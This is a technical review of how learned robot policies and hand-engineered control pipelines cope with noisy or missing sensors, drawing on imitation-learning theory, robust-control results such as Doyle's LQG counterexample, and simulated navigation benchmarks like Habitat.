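A policy trained on clean readings has never had to act on noisy ones. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated robot to cross a 10-metre-square maze using 20 lidar distances. They then added noise of up to 5 metres to the lidar readings inside a randomly placed zone, 7 metres on a side. The robot reached its goal in 26 of 100 runs, down from 79 without the noise. It crashed in 24 runs and ran out of time in the other 50, often after barely moving. Nobody had trained the robot to stop when its readings were unreliable, so its failure to move was probably an accidental response to unfamiliar input, and another policy might have driven on.

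In imitation learning, even a brief sensor error can have lasting effects. Suppose glare makes a car drift to the edge of its lane. If the demonstrators always drove in the middle, the view from the edge is new to the policy even after the glare has gone. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the situations in the training data. This is called compounding error.

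*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on a learned policy's mistakes. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations an expert encounters, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average over *T* steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the intuition using a policy that never recovers from its first mistake. If that mistake occurs at step *t*, the policy loses all the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001, it loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the task length nearly quadruples the loss. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

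Correction data can make this growth linear. In the DAgger (dataset aggregation) method of Ross and colleagues, the learned policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The policy then trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a constant, the bound on the extra cost becomes *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learned policies themselves reach, and *u* is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If *u* is 5 and ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200. But if a mistake cannot be undone, as when a robot falls down the stairs, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

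Imitation without corrections can avoid quadratic growth only under certain assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid it in general, even with an active learner. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary imitation can achieve linear growth if the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same rule at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.

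That guarantee is hard to carry over to robots whose speeds and steering angles vary continuously, because a policy can rarely match the expert's action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy trained only on expert data grows exponentially with *T*, even though the systems damp out disturbances by themselves. These are worst cases, and many real robots may behave much better.

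Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the problem, including diffusion policies and demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. Another is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking keeps errors from building up if the system is stable without feedback. They get more varied data by adding noise during some of the demonstrations, so that the expert has to correct the deviations. Because this noise disturbs the robot's movement and not its sensor readings, it teaches the policy to recover but not to discount a sensor.

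### Copying the previous action

A policy can also match its training data through a shortcut that fails in use. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The demonstrator brakes at every step until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy can usually infer the previous action from the last two camera frames, which show whether the car is moving. If it repeats that action, it is right at every step except the one where the light changes, so on the road it would never set off.

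To look for this shortcut, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the last two observations in six simulated control tasks. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous ones. For a hopping robot, the network's error was one-eighth as large on the learned policy's actions as on the expert's, which means the policy was much more repetitive. Some policies for a running robot never started to move. Across the tasks, more repetitive policies tended to earn lower rewards.

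Open-loop tests can hide a policy's reliance on copying the previous action, because in a recording that action is the expert's and copying it usually gives the right answer. Longer histories often improved predictions on recorded data but made the robot perform worse. Copying also makes some sensor faults more dangerous. If a camera keeps repeating its last good image, successive frames look the same, which in the training data usually meant that the car was standing still. A policy that copies could then brake on an open road.

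A simple remedy is to hide part of the history during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system that trained without the car's past positions in half of the examples. In the tasks of Wen and colleagues, randomly dropping parts of past observations did not work, and it lowered a walking robot's score from 592 to 283. They instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalized the policy when the network could do this easily. This raised the score to 1,296. DAgger, which requires access to an expert, reached 2,170 with 1,000 queries. The penalty did not significantly improve policies that used images.

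*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) found that older policies, trained to output a single best action, still repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did. Newer diffusion policies had the opposite problem, because their successive actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable from each other than in the demonstrations. Training these policies to predict their past actions as well as future ones tripled their average success rate. According to *BPP* (2026), adding past observations still often makes robot imitation worse, because policies can learn irrelevant temporal patterns even when they do not copy actions.

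### Varying the training conditions

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar conditions is domain randomization, which randomly varies the training conditions so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the training range. Designers can randomize the lighting, room layout, robot mass or sensor noise.

*Flying on Imagination* (Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis, 2026) trained quadrotor policies in simulation with obstacles in one fixed arrangement, in five arrangements, or in new positions each time. The policy trained on one arrangement reached the goal in 99.5% of flights there, but in 54.5% when the researchers doubled the number of obstacles and placed them randomly. Training on five arrangements hardly improved the result in this harder test (55.5%). Training on fully random positions gave 67%, and on positions spread more evenly over the room 72%, but with 200 flights per policy the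 difference between 67% and 72% could be chance. The policy trained on evenly spread obstacles still succeeded in 97% of flights in the fixed arrangement, slightly less than the policy trained only on that arrangement.

Training with randomized sensor errors reduced performance under clean sensing more in the maze of Wisniewski and colleagues. The PPO policy trained on clean lidar reached 83% of its goals with clean sensing and 35% with the 7-metre noise zone. A version trained with 3-metre noise zones reached 68% and 54% in the same two conditions. The noise-trained policy overtook the clean-trained one at a zone size of about 5 metres, so a robot that rarely meets such severe noise would do better with the clean-trained policy. With TD3, another standard algorithm, the clean-trained version did best at every noise level.

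The noise-trained PPO policy also took more risks than the clean-trained one. In 100 runs with the largest noise zone, it reached 49 goals and crashed 51 times, compared with 26 goals and 24 crashes for the clean-trained policy. It took these risks because the reward was about as low for running out of time as for crashing, so a robot that could not see had little to lose by driving on. A larger crash penalty might have produced a more careful policy, but the researchers did not test this.

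### Sensor dropout and adversarial training

Sensor dropout switches off randomly chosen sensors during training so that a policy cannot depend on any single one. *Learning End-to-End Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for a simulated racing car, which lost little performance in noise and could still drive when some of its sensors failed. Sensor dropout only works if the remaining sensors supply enough information for the task.

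Training with random dropout prepares a policy better for missing readings than for wrong ones. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) compared several training methods in a driving simulator while up to five sensors failed. A policy trained with random dropout was still sensitive to glare and delayed images because it had no way to select which sensors to ignore. Adding Gaussian noise to the training data helped against moderate Gaussian noise, but performance fell noticeably as the failures became more severe.

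Adversarial observation training replaces random noise with the most harmful errors. Usually, an adversary changes what the policy observes, within a set limit, but leaves the robot's true state unchanged. The policy trains to perform well despite these changes. Wisniewski and colleagues cite work by Korkmaz, who found that policies trained this way can be more vulnerable to blur and changes in brightness than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that the adversary's changes are small and precisely targeted, while blur affects the whole image. A theorem discussed in the next section shows that, for some control problems, greater accuracy reduces robustness.

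### Memory and world models

A policy with memory can compare a bad reading with earlier ones, as a Kalman filter does. In Malili's nut task, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise kept 19% of their sensitivity with one frame and 49% with four, averaged over all three axes of the object's position. The difference is probably because several independent readings together are more reliable than one.

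A world model is a more elaborate form of memory. DreamerV3, a widely used example, keeps an internal state that summarizes what has happened so far. At each step it predicts the current state from the previous one and the robot's last action, then corrects this prediction with the new sensor reading. These two steps resemble the prediction and update steps of a Kalman filter, but the network learns both from data, and no engineer specifies a noise variance. A walking robot discussed later uses a related component, a learned belief encoder.

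Wisniewski and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with PPO, TD3 and a version of PPO with memory (PPO-LSTM). The robots navigated by camera, and in some tests the image went black inside a 3-metre zone. The table gives the share of goals reached.

| Algorithm | Trained and tested on clean images | Trained with blackouts, tested on clean images | Trained and tested with blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
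| TD3 | 88.8% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| PPO-LSTM | 82.2% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| PPO | 71.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

DreamerV3 had the highest score in every column. When trained without blackouts, it still reached 73.2% of its goals when the camera failed, against 68.4% for TD3, but this gap is smaller than the standard error of DreamerV3's result. Among the policies trained with blackouts, PPO kept the largest share of its clean score (97%, against 93% for DreamerV3) because that score was low. PPO-LSTM did worse than plain PPO when both had trained with blackouts, so memory alone did not help. All four algorithms did much worse in larger blackout zones.

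DreamerV3 may lead partly because it learns faster. The policies in this 2024 benchmark trained for about 500,000 steps. In the quadrotor study by Zanatta and colleagues, PPO reached no goals after a million steps, while DreamerV3 reached between 88% and 99.5%, depending on the layout. PPO needed between 1.9 and 7.5 million steps to catch up, and after 15 million it was slightly ahead in every layout. A comparison after short training therefore favours DreamerV3 even when all the sensors work.

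Later results on world models under sensor noise are mixed. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) reports that its own world model lost 8% of its performance when lidar readings had a typical error of 10 centimetres, compared with 31% for TD3 and 23% for SAC, another standard algorithm. But in the driving simulator of Zollicoffer and colleagues, unmodified DreamerV3 declined more steeply than any of the modified versions, and its score often fell to zero or below as sensors failed. A world model normally uses every reading to update its internal state, so a bad reading can corrupt that state and the predictions that follow.

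Zollicoffer and colleagues addressed this by measuring how far each sensor's reading would move the internal state from its predicted value. Their system ignores the sensors that would move it furthest, much like the gate on a Kalman filter. It did best overall, although delayed images still reduced its score, and every test left at least one sensor undamaged. For a robot with a single camera, a similar system discards bad images and continues on the model's predictions. For that system, the share of bad images generally mattered more than how badly each was corrupted.

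Predictions can replace the sensors only for a short time. Zanatta and colleagues flew a real quadrotor 24.7 metres along a corridor, repeatedly giving the policy 2.5 seconds of sensor data followed by 5 seconds of predictions alone. The quadrotor avoided all the obstacles, although the error in the predicted depth images grew by about 60% over each interval without data. However, the obstacles did not move, and new sensor data arrived after each interval. The predictions could not have included a person who stepped into the corridor while the sensors were off.

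## Which limits of feedback control bind both kinds?

Some difficulties come from the machine and its sensors, regardless of the software that connects them. For example, a pole balanced on a cart falls quickly, and if the camera captures only part of the pole, a hand-engineered controller and a learned policy lack the same information. Control theorists have proved several results about these difficulties, mostly for linear systems.

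### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the textbook way to control a linear system from noisy readings. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to get the command. If the model is right, this combination minimizes the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort.

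The model is never exactly right, so engineers also want a gain margin, the factor by which the real effect of a command can differ from the modelled effect before the system becomes unstable. In continuous time, an LQR that receives the true state has a guaranteed margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

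Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables, one sensor and one command. The designer chooses *q*, the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The optimal regulator gain is then *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and the optimal filter gain is *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). If each command has *m* times its modelled effect, the system can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

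1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0

Both gains multiply the modelling error, *m* − 1. With *q* and σ at 1,000, each gain is about 33.7 and their product about 1,135. The system is then unstable if commands are 0.09% stronger than modelled or 2.8% weaker. Larger values of *q* and σ shrink the margin towards zero. Designers at the time often raised these two settings to try to make a controller less sensitive, but here doing so makes it more sensitive.

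The counterexample shows that an LQG controller can be optimal and still fragile, but not that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

Reinforcement learning on the same problem produces a controller with a similar weakness. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) converted Doyle's example to steps of 0.1 seconds and searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The LQG controller was stable for *m* between 0.9802 and 1.0007. The learned policy, whose cost was about 8% higher, was stable between 0.9633 and 1.0109. More training data would not have helped, because the search used the exact reward, not an estimate from trials.

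Randomly varying the strength of the commands by up to 40% during training did widen the margin, but it also raised the control cost. Stronger random disturbances, by contrast, shrink the margin in this example. A disturbance pushes the system from outside, whereas an error in *m* changes how the system responds to its own controller, so training on one does not prepare a policy for the other.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, extended the analysis to any algorithm that turns recorded data into a stabilizing linear controller. Given enough data, the expected extra cost, in the worst case among systems close to the one studied, is at least

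¼ · Tr(*HF*⁻¹)/*N*

where *N* is the number of recorded runs. *H* measures how steeply the cost rises if the designer has the system's parameters slightly wrong, and *F* how much one run reveals about those parameters. The bound also applies to controllers that receive a stack of past observations.

In a variant of Doyle's example, a single number *v* sets both the sensor noise variance and the penalty on control effort, and the extra cost after *N* runs is proportional to 1/(*Nv*^1.5). If *v* falls by a factor of 100, the algorithm needs 1,000 times as many runs to keep the extra cost the same. Learning becomes harder as the sensor gets better because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive. Lee and colleagues call this example contrived but note similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

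### Accuracy against robustness

A filter can also be too closely fitted to its sensor. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, consider a vehicle that gets its position from camera images through a learned perception map. The engineers estimate the map's noise statistics from the training data, then choose the fixed gain *K* of a linear filter. A filter is more accurate when its error variance under the learned statistics is lower, and more sensitive when that variance rises faster with the sensor's noise variance. The paper's theorem is that any filter that is as insensitive as its accuracy allows can become more accurate only by becoming more sensitive. The Kalman filter is the most accurate of these filters and therefore the most sensitive.

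In the earlier corridor example, the sensitivity is *K*/(2 − *K*). The table shows how the filter tuned for the clean sensor and the one tuned for the dirty sensor each perform in both conditions.

| Filter tuned for | Gain | Sensitivity | Typical error, clean sensor | Typical error, dirty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensor | 0.39 | 0.24 | 12 cm | 31 cm |
| Dirty sensor | 0.15 | 0.08 | 17 cm | 23 cm |

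The crossing level of the two filters is a typical reading error of 35 centimetres.

Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated vehicle following a path. The controller with the Kalman filter tracked the path better when the noise variance was at its expected value of 0.1, but a controller with a less sensitive filter tracked it better when the variance was 2.5. They also tried six filters on perception errors from CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear and rainy weather. Although the theorem assumes Gaussian errors and these were not Gaussian, the most accurate filter was still the most sensitive.

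The theorem covers linear filters whose gain stays fixed. A filter that detects the change and adjusts its gain, as FusionCore does, can come close to the better result in both columns, though detection takes time. A learned policy with memory might do the same. The theorem therefore does not prove that an accurate neural network must be fragile, although the noise-trained maze robot in the previous section showed a similar trade-off.

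### Balancing a pole through a camera

What a camera can see also limits control. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) simulated a cart that had to keep a one-metre pole upright for ten seconds. They hid the top of the pole from the camera, and the controller received only the distance to the highest visible point, called the fixation point.

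A low fixation point makes the task harder because the point first has to move the wrong way. To move the point forwards, the cart must first roll backwards so that the pole leans forwards. As a result, any stabilizing linear controller amplifies the worst kind of sensor noise by a factor of at least |(*pq* − 1)/(*p* − *q*)|, where *p* describes how fast the pole falls and *q* depends on the height of the fixation point. With the values in this experiment, this minimum is 2.1 if the point is at 90 centimetres, 2.9 at 80 and 3.9 at 70.

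The researchers compared reinforcement learning (RL) with H-infinity control, a classical method of designing a controller for the worst case within an assumed range of model errors. The H-infinity controller was designed from a linear model based on recorded movements of the cart. Both controllers used either exact distances or a neural network's estimates from depth or colour images. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the pole stayed up for the full ten seconds.

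| Fixation point | RL: exact | RL: depth | RL: colour | H-infinity: exact | H-infinity: depth | H-infinity: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 100% | 100% | 58% | 76% | 66% | 35% |
| 90 cm | 100% | 99% | 1% | 57% | 41% | 31% |
| 80 cm | 100% | 69% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 cm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both controllers did worse as the fixation point moved down and as the readings got noisier. The noise was small, with a typical error of 0.25% of the measured range for colour images and 0.03% for depth images. Learning also took longer with lower fixation points and noisier readings.

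For H-infinity control, Xu and colleagues also measured the largest starting angle from which the controller could recover. With exact distances, this angle dropped from 7.05 degrees with a fixation point at 100 centimetres to 4.98 degrees at 70. It dropped further when the controller's model came from noisy camera estimates. The controller usually balanced the pole perfectly from angles within its limit, but the pole fell almost at once from larger ones. This explains an exception to RL's general lead. With colour images at 90 centimetres, H-infinity control completed 31% of trials and RL 1%, although the RL policy kept the pole up slightly longer on average (5.0 seconds against 4.6).

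The theory predicts the direction of these results better than their size. At 70 centimetres both controllers failed every trial even with exact distances and so no sensor noise to amplify, so errors in the fitted model and the difficulty of learning must have contributed. The analysis by Lee and colleagues supports the role of learning difficulty. In a simpler system that also moves the wrong way first, the extra cost of learning from a given amount of data can be many times the cost of optimal control.

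### Guarantees near the training data

Other results give conditions under which a controller with imperfect perception is safe. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats the perception software as a "virtual sensor" that reports the position plus an error. The error is at most *R*₀ at the training points and, within a distance *r* of them, grows by at most *S* per metre.

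Staying near the training data therefore keeps the perception error small. A small error, in turn, keeps the robot near the data, because the robot's distance from the data is at most *D* + Φ*E*. Here *D* is the distance it would have with perfect perception, *E* is the largest perception error, and Φ is the most by which the controller can amplify such errors into deviations. Together, the two bounds limit the distance to

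(*D* + Φ*R*₀)/(1 − *S*Φ)

as long as *S*Φ is below 1 and the result does not exceed *r*.

Suppose a car's camera system is off by at most 5 centimetres at the training points and by up to 20 centimetres more for each metre away from them. This error bound holds up to 1 metre from the training points, and the planned path stays within 30 centimetres of them. If Φ is 2, the car stays within 67 centimetres of the training points, so the guarantee holds. If Φ is 4, the formula gives 2.5 metres, which is beyond the 1-metre limit, so the guarantee no longer holds. The designer therefore looks for the best controller with Φ no higher than 2.8.

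Outside the region, nothing limits the error, and mistakes can compound as they do in imitation learning. In Dean and colleagues' CARLA simulations, ordinary controllers, including LQG, drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed, while controllers designed with the limit on Φ stayed close. The perception system was either a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a simplified ORB-SLAM that matched each image against a stored set. Both became less accurate further from their data, so a hand-engineered localizer can have a trusted region too.

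The limit on Φ is not always too strict, even though robust control is known for being overcautious. Dean and colleagues construct systems that can become unstable as soon as *S*Φ reaches 1.

The guarantee requires the vehicle's dynamics to be linear and known, and the main analysis also assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state. Rain or a dirty lens changes the image without changing the state, so a bound measured in clear weather does not cover those conditions. Measuring *S* also requires dense sampling around every training point. With samples spaced a tenth of *r* apart, the paper's formula gives 100 samples per training point for two state variables and a million for six.

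In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to linear dynamics. Their system uses a pretrained vision network to compress each image into a few numbers and gives each number an error bound that depends on the robot's state. As in tube-based MPC, feedback keeps the robot within a tube around a planned path, but the system plans the path and the feedback together, so it can choose a route where the camera gives better information. They tested it with camera images on a simulated car and quadrotor and on a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A simulated humanoid with 59 state variables did a backflip, but it used partial measurements of its state instead of images. The safety guarantee still depends on error bounds calibrated from data, so it does not hold if real errors exceed them.

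### Certifying a controller around fragile perception

Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, allow for perception that is accurate in some situations and badly wrong in others. They collect pairs of true and perceived states and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. For any perceived state, the model outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability.

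The algorithm then trains a neural-network controller together with a barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. Training penalizes the controller if, at any sampled state in the ellipsoid, *h* would fall by more than 10% of its current value per second. If *h* never falls faster than this, it cannot reach zero, so the robot stays in the safe region. If training cannot meet this condition at some states, the algorithm collects more perception data around them and tries again. If it still fails, it returns a list of those states so engineers can improve the perception there.

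One test used a learned lane detector for lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. Each run started with the car in a position from which it would soon leave the lane without steering. The car left the lane in 61% of ten-second runs when the controller treated the perceived state as exact, and less often when the controller allowed for uncertainty in that state.

The word "certifiably" needs some caution because the 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole trajectory, as Sun and colleagues point out. If errors were independent, the chance that 100 successive ellipsoids all contained the true state would be 0.6%. The safety theorem no longer applies once the true state falls outside an ellipsoid, though the vehicle may still be in its lane. The theorem also requires the barrier condition to hold for every possible state, but training checks only a finite sample.

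### Limits set by the sensor's information

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) gives an upper bound on the average reward that any policy can achieve with a given sensor, regardless of the policy's design or computing power. The bound does not require linear equations. For a single decision, it depends on the best reward possible without the sensor and on how much information the sensor gives about the state.

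Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and only one side is open, with equal odds for each. Without a sensor, it succeeds half the time. If its sensor identifies the open side correctly 80% of the time, the bound is exactly 80%, and neither a better planner nor a larger network can beat it. For longer tasks, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound step by step, working backwards from the end. Their examples include catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor.

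Calculating the bound requires a probability model of the sensor's output in every state, and nobody has one for a car's cameras in city traffic. The other results in this section are no easier to apply to a modern driving stack, which has no known linear model and shares the road with drivers who react to it. They can suggest a cause when such a system fails, such as a filter fitted too closely to clear weather, but they cannot predict its score. Majumdar and colleagues open their work by asking whether a car with only cameras has a higher minimum collision rate than one with more types of sensor, but their small examples do not answer the question.

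## Which did better in simulated navigation?

In the first direct comparisons, in 2019, hand-engineered pipelines did better than learned agents when depth images were accurate, and learned agents did better when depth was missing or poor. (An agent is a simulated robot together with its software.) Learned agents with far more training soon overtook the pipelines on clean data. But they failed almost completely on a 2020 benchmark that added noise and did not provide their exact position. They recovered only after designers gave them a way to estimate where they were.

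### With and without a depth camera

Mishkin and colleagues tested the two systems described at the start of this report in three sets of simulated buildings: empty synthetic houses, furnished synthetic houses and scans of real interiors. The robot had 50 seconds to reach each goal. The main score was success weighted by path length. A failed trial scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the robot's path, so a robot that drives twice as far as necessary scores 50%. The table gives the mean score over the three sets.

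| Information available to the robot | Hand-engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction to the goal ("blind") | 45.9% | 31.4% |
| The same, plus colour images | 6.1% | 44.0% |
| The same, plus colour and depth images | 67.9% | 49.1% |
| The same, plus colour, depth and exact pose | 82.0% | not tested |

The blind hand-engineered robot drives straight towards the goal. Its score of 45.9% means many routes had little in the way. The learned robot with both cameras scored only 3 points higher.

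Adding a colour camera cut the hand-engineered robot's score by 40 points because the robot then stopped driving straight to the goal and relied on ORB-SLAM2 for its position. With colour alone, ORB-SLAM2 kept losing track of the position because the robot mostly turned on the spot or drove straight ahead, often past blank walls, which gives a single camera little information for tracking. A single colour camera also cannot distinguish a small room nearby from a large one further away, so each time ORB-SLAM2 restarted after losing track, the robot had to look down at the floor and work out the scale from its known height. This took about 4 seconds, so three restarts used a quarter of the time.

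The designers could have programmed the robot to ignore its camera and drive straight ahead, which would have brought the score back to 45.9%, but they chose not to because that would only have repeated the blind result. The 6.1% is therefore the score of a pipeline with no fallback. A person steering the same robot from low-resolution colour images scored about 88%, so such images do contain the necessary information.

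Estimated depth recovered most of the loss. The pipeline averaged 42.9% when a neural network estimated depth from each colour image and 37.4% when depth was computed from a pair of cameras, both still below the blind score. The network worked better in the synthetic houses, while the pair of cameras worked better in the scanned interiors, where richly textured surfaces are easier to match between two images. The main problem was small errors in the estimated distances, which distorted both the map and the robot's estimated position.

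The 44.0% reported for the learned robot with colour alone is probably a misprint. Mishkin and colleagues give identical figures for its path-weighted score, its success rate and the average share of time it had left. All three could be right only if the robot reached its goals instantly. With colour alone, the learned robot did far better than the pipeline, whichever measure the figure belongs to.

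Clutter also affected the two systems differently. With both cameras, the pipeline scored 65.7% in empty houses and 70.2% in the scanned interiors, because furniture and texture give ORB-SLAM2 more points to track. The learned robot's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%.

### Noisy and estimated depth

Mishkin and colleagues removed a sensor, while Kojima and Deng (2019), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, made one less accurate. Their hand-engineered agent estimates its movement by aligning the points in each depth image with those in the previous one, using iterative closest point (ICP), then builds a grid map and plans a path. In synthetic houses, they compared it with UNREAL, an end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning. On scanned floors of real buildings, they compared it with the Cognitive Mapper and Planner (CMP), a network with built-in mapping and planning stages, trained by imitation.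 With clean depth, the hand-engineered approach did clearly better in the houses and better on most measures on the scanned floors.

Kojima and Deng then added independent Gaussian noise to every depth pixel, scaled to the length of the robot's step. At their 50% level, the standard deviation was 3.3 centimetres in the houses, where a step is 20 centimetres, and 13.3 centimetres on the scanned floors, where a step is 80. In the houses, UNREAL's success hardly changed, while the hand-engineered agent's fell below it. On the scanned floors, even a little noise made both agents worse, but CMP's success then levelled off, and at one noise level CMP led by more than 35 percentage points.

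The simulator gave both agents their exact position on those floors, so the hand-engineered agent's losses must have come from its map and the plans based on it, not from its localizer.

The researchers also replaced the depth images with depth estimates that a neural network made from colour images. The table gives the share of goals reached in small houses (two rooms) and medium houses (three to five rooms).

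| Houses | Agent | Clean depth | Estimated depth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hand-engineered | 74.2% | 11.4% | 15% |
| Small | UNREAL | 47.8% | 40.8% | 85% |
| Medium | Hand-engineered | 76.0% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Medium | UNREAL | 17.7% | 13.7% | 77% |

In the medium houses, UNREAL had a retention of 77% but still reached only about one goal in seven. Its success rate could not fall far, because it already failed four times out of five with perfect depth images. The hand-engineered agent's success rate fell almost to zero, but neither agent would be useful in a medium house with this sensor.

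UNREAL probably makes little use of its depth images, which would explain why bad depth did it so little harm. Even with clean depth, about two-thirds of its forward moves ended in a collision, compared with about 6% for the hand-engineered agent. Kojima and Deng did not test this explanation.

Estimated depth did much more damage here than in the experiments of Mishkin and colleagues, where it brought the pipeline close to the blind score. This is probably partly because the localizer used here, ICP, had only the estimated depth, whereas their localizer, ORB-SLAM2, also tracks points in the colour images. The routes here were also harder. Every one passed through at least one door, so a robot could rarely succeed by driving straight ahead. The two teams also used different depth networks. A result for one hand-engineered pipeline is therefore weak evidence of how badly another would fail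 with the same kind of sensor.

### How fair were the 2019 comparisons?

The learned agents had little training by later standards. The agent of Mishkin and colleagues trained for 5 million steps, and UNREAL for 13.2 million. Mishkin and colleagues found no significant improvement in runs of 8 to 10 million steps, but they already suspected that their agent needed far more. However, Kojima and Deng reported UNREAL's best result from five training runs, which favours the learned side.

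The hand-engineered agent had no special protection against the added noise. Its ICP program discards outliers, and its map gives less weight to distant obstacles, but Kojima and Deng do not describe retuning either for noisy images. A simple filter might have helped a good deal. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours would reduce independent noise from 3.3 centimetres to 1.1, although it would also blur the edges of obstacles. The filter would do little for estimated depth, where errors can make a whole wall appear too near or too far.

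Kojima and Deng also do not describe retraining UNREAL or CMP with noise, so their experiment compares how systems handle an unexpected fault. An engineer who knows in advance that the depth camera is noisy could improve both kinds of system, and we cannot tell from the 2019 results which would then be better.

### More training reverses the result

In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a much faster simulator, which let them train agents with PPO for 75 million steps. They used the hand-engineered pipeline of Mishkin and colleagues with its original settings. The learned agent with a depth camera matched the pipeline after about 10 million steps in the Gibson collection of scanned buildings and about 30 million in the Matterport3D collection. In the final tests, the agent's path-weighted scores were 79% on Gibson and 54% on Matterport3D, compared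 with 51% and 39% for the pipeline. Savva and colleagues note that if they had stopped training at 5 million steps, they too would have concluded that the pipeline was better.

This result is also limited because nobody retuned the pipeline for the new simulator and all the sensors were free of noise. The learned agents also received their exact position and heading at every step, while the pipeline still had to estimate its own with ORB-SLAM2. In the earlier experiments, exact pose had raised the pipeline's score from 67.9% to 82.0%, so part of the learned agent's lead may have come from having exact pose data.

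Training then grew to more than a billion frames, which took about six months of GPU time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained at this scale reached 99.6% of their goals. These agents still had noise-free cameras and exact positions.

### Taking away the exact position

The 2020 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, took these advantages away. The organizers removed the position and heading sensor and added Gaussian noise to the colour images, realistic noise to the depth images, and movement errors measured on a real LoCoBot robot. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) also reports that the robot no longer slid along walls when it hit them and that each turn was 30 degrees instead of 10.

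Under these conditions, the kind of agent that had previously reached 99.6% of its goals reached only 0.3%. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) reports a success rate of about 5% for early attempts to reuse such methods.

The missing position seems to have caused more of the fall than sensor noise did. When Zhao and colleagues kept the noise but gave their own policy its true position, it reached 97% of its goals. An agent that earlier researchers had trained without the position sensor for 2.5 billion frames had a path-weighted score of only 15%, even though its images and movements were free of noise. These figures come from different agents and test sets, so we can't use them to calculate each cause's exact share of the fall.

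Hand-engineered localization had trouble with the new conditions too. In *Differentiable SLAM-net*, Karkus, Cai and Hsu (2021) carefully tuned ORB-SLAM for the challenge and ran it on recorded journeys with colour and depth images. They counted a journey as a success if the final position error was below 36 centimetres, the distance within which the challenge requires a robot to stop.

| Conditions | Successful journeys |
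|---|---|
| Noisy images and movement, about 3 frames a second | 3.8% |
| Sensor noise removed | 7.5% |
| Sensor and movement noise removed | 18.0% |
| Noise kept, about 30 frames a second | 30.4% |
| Noise removed and about 30 frames a second | 86.0% |

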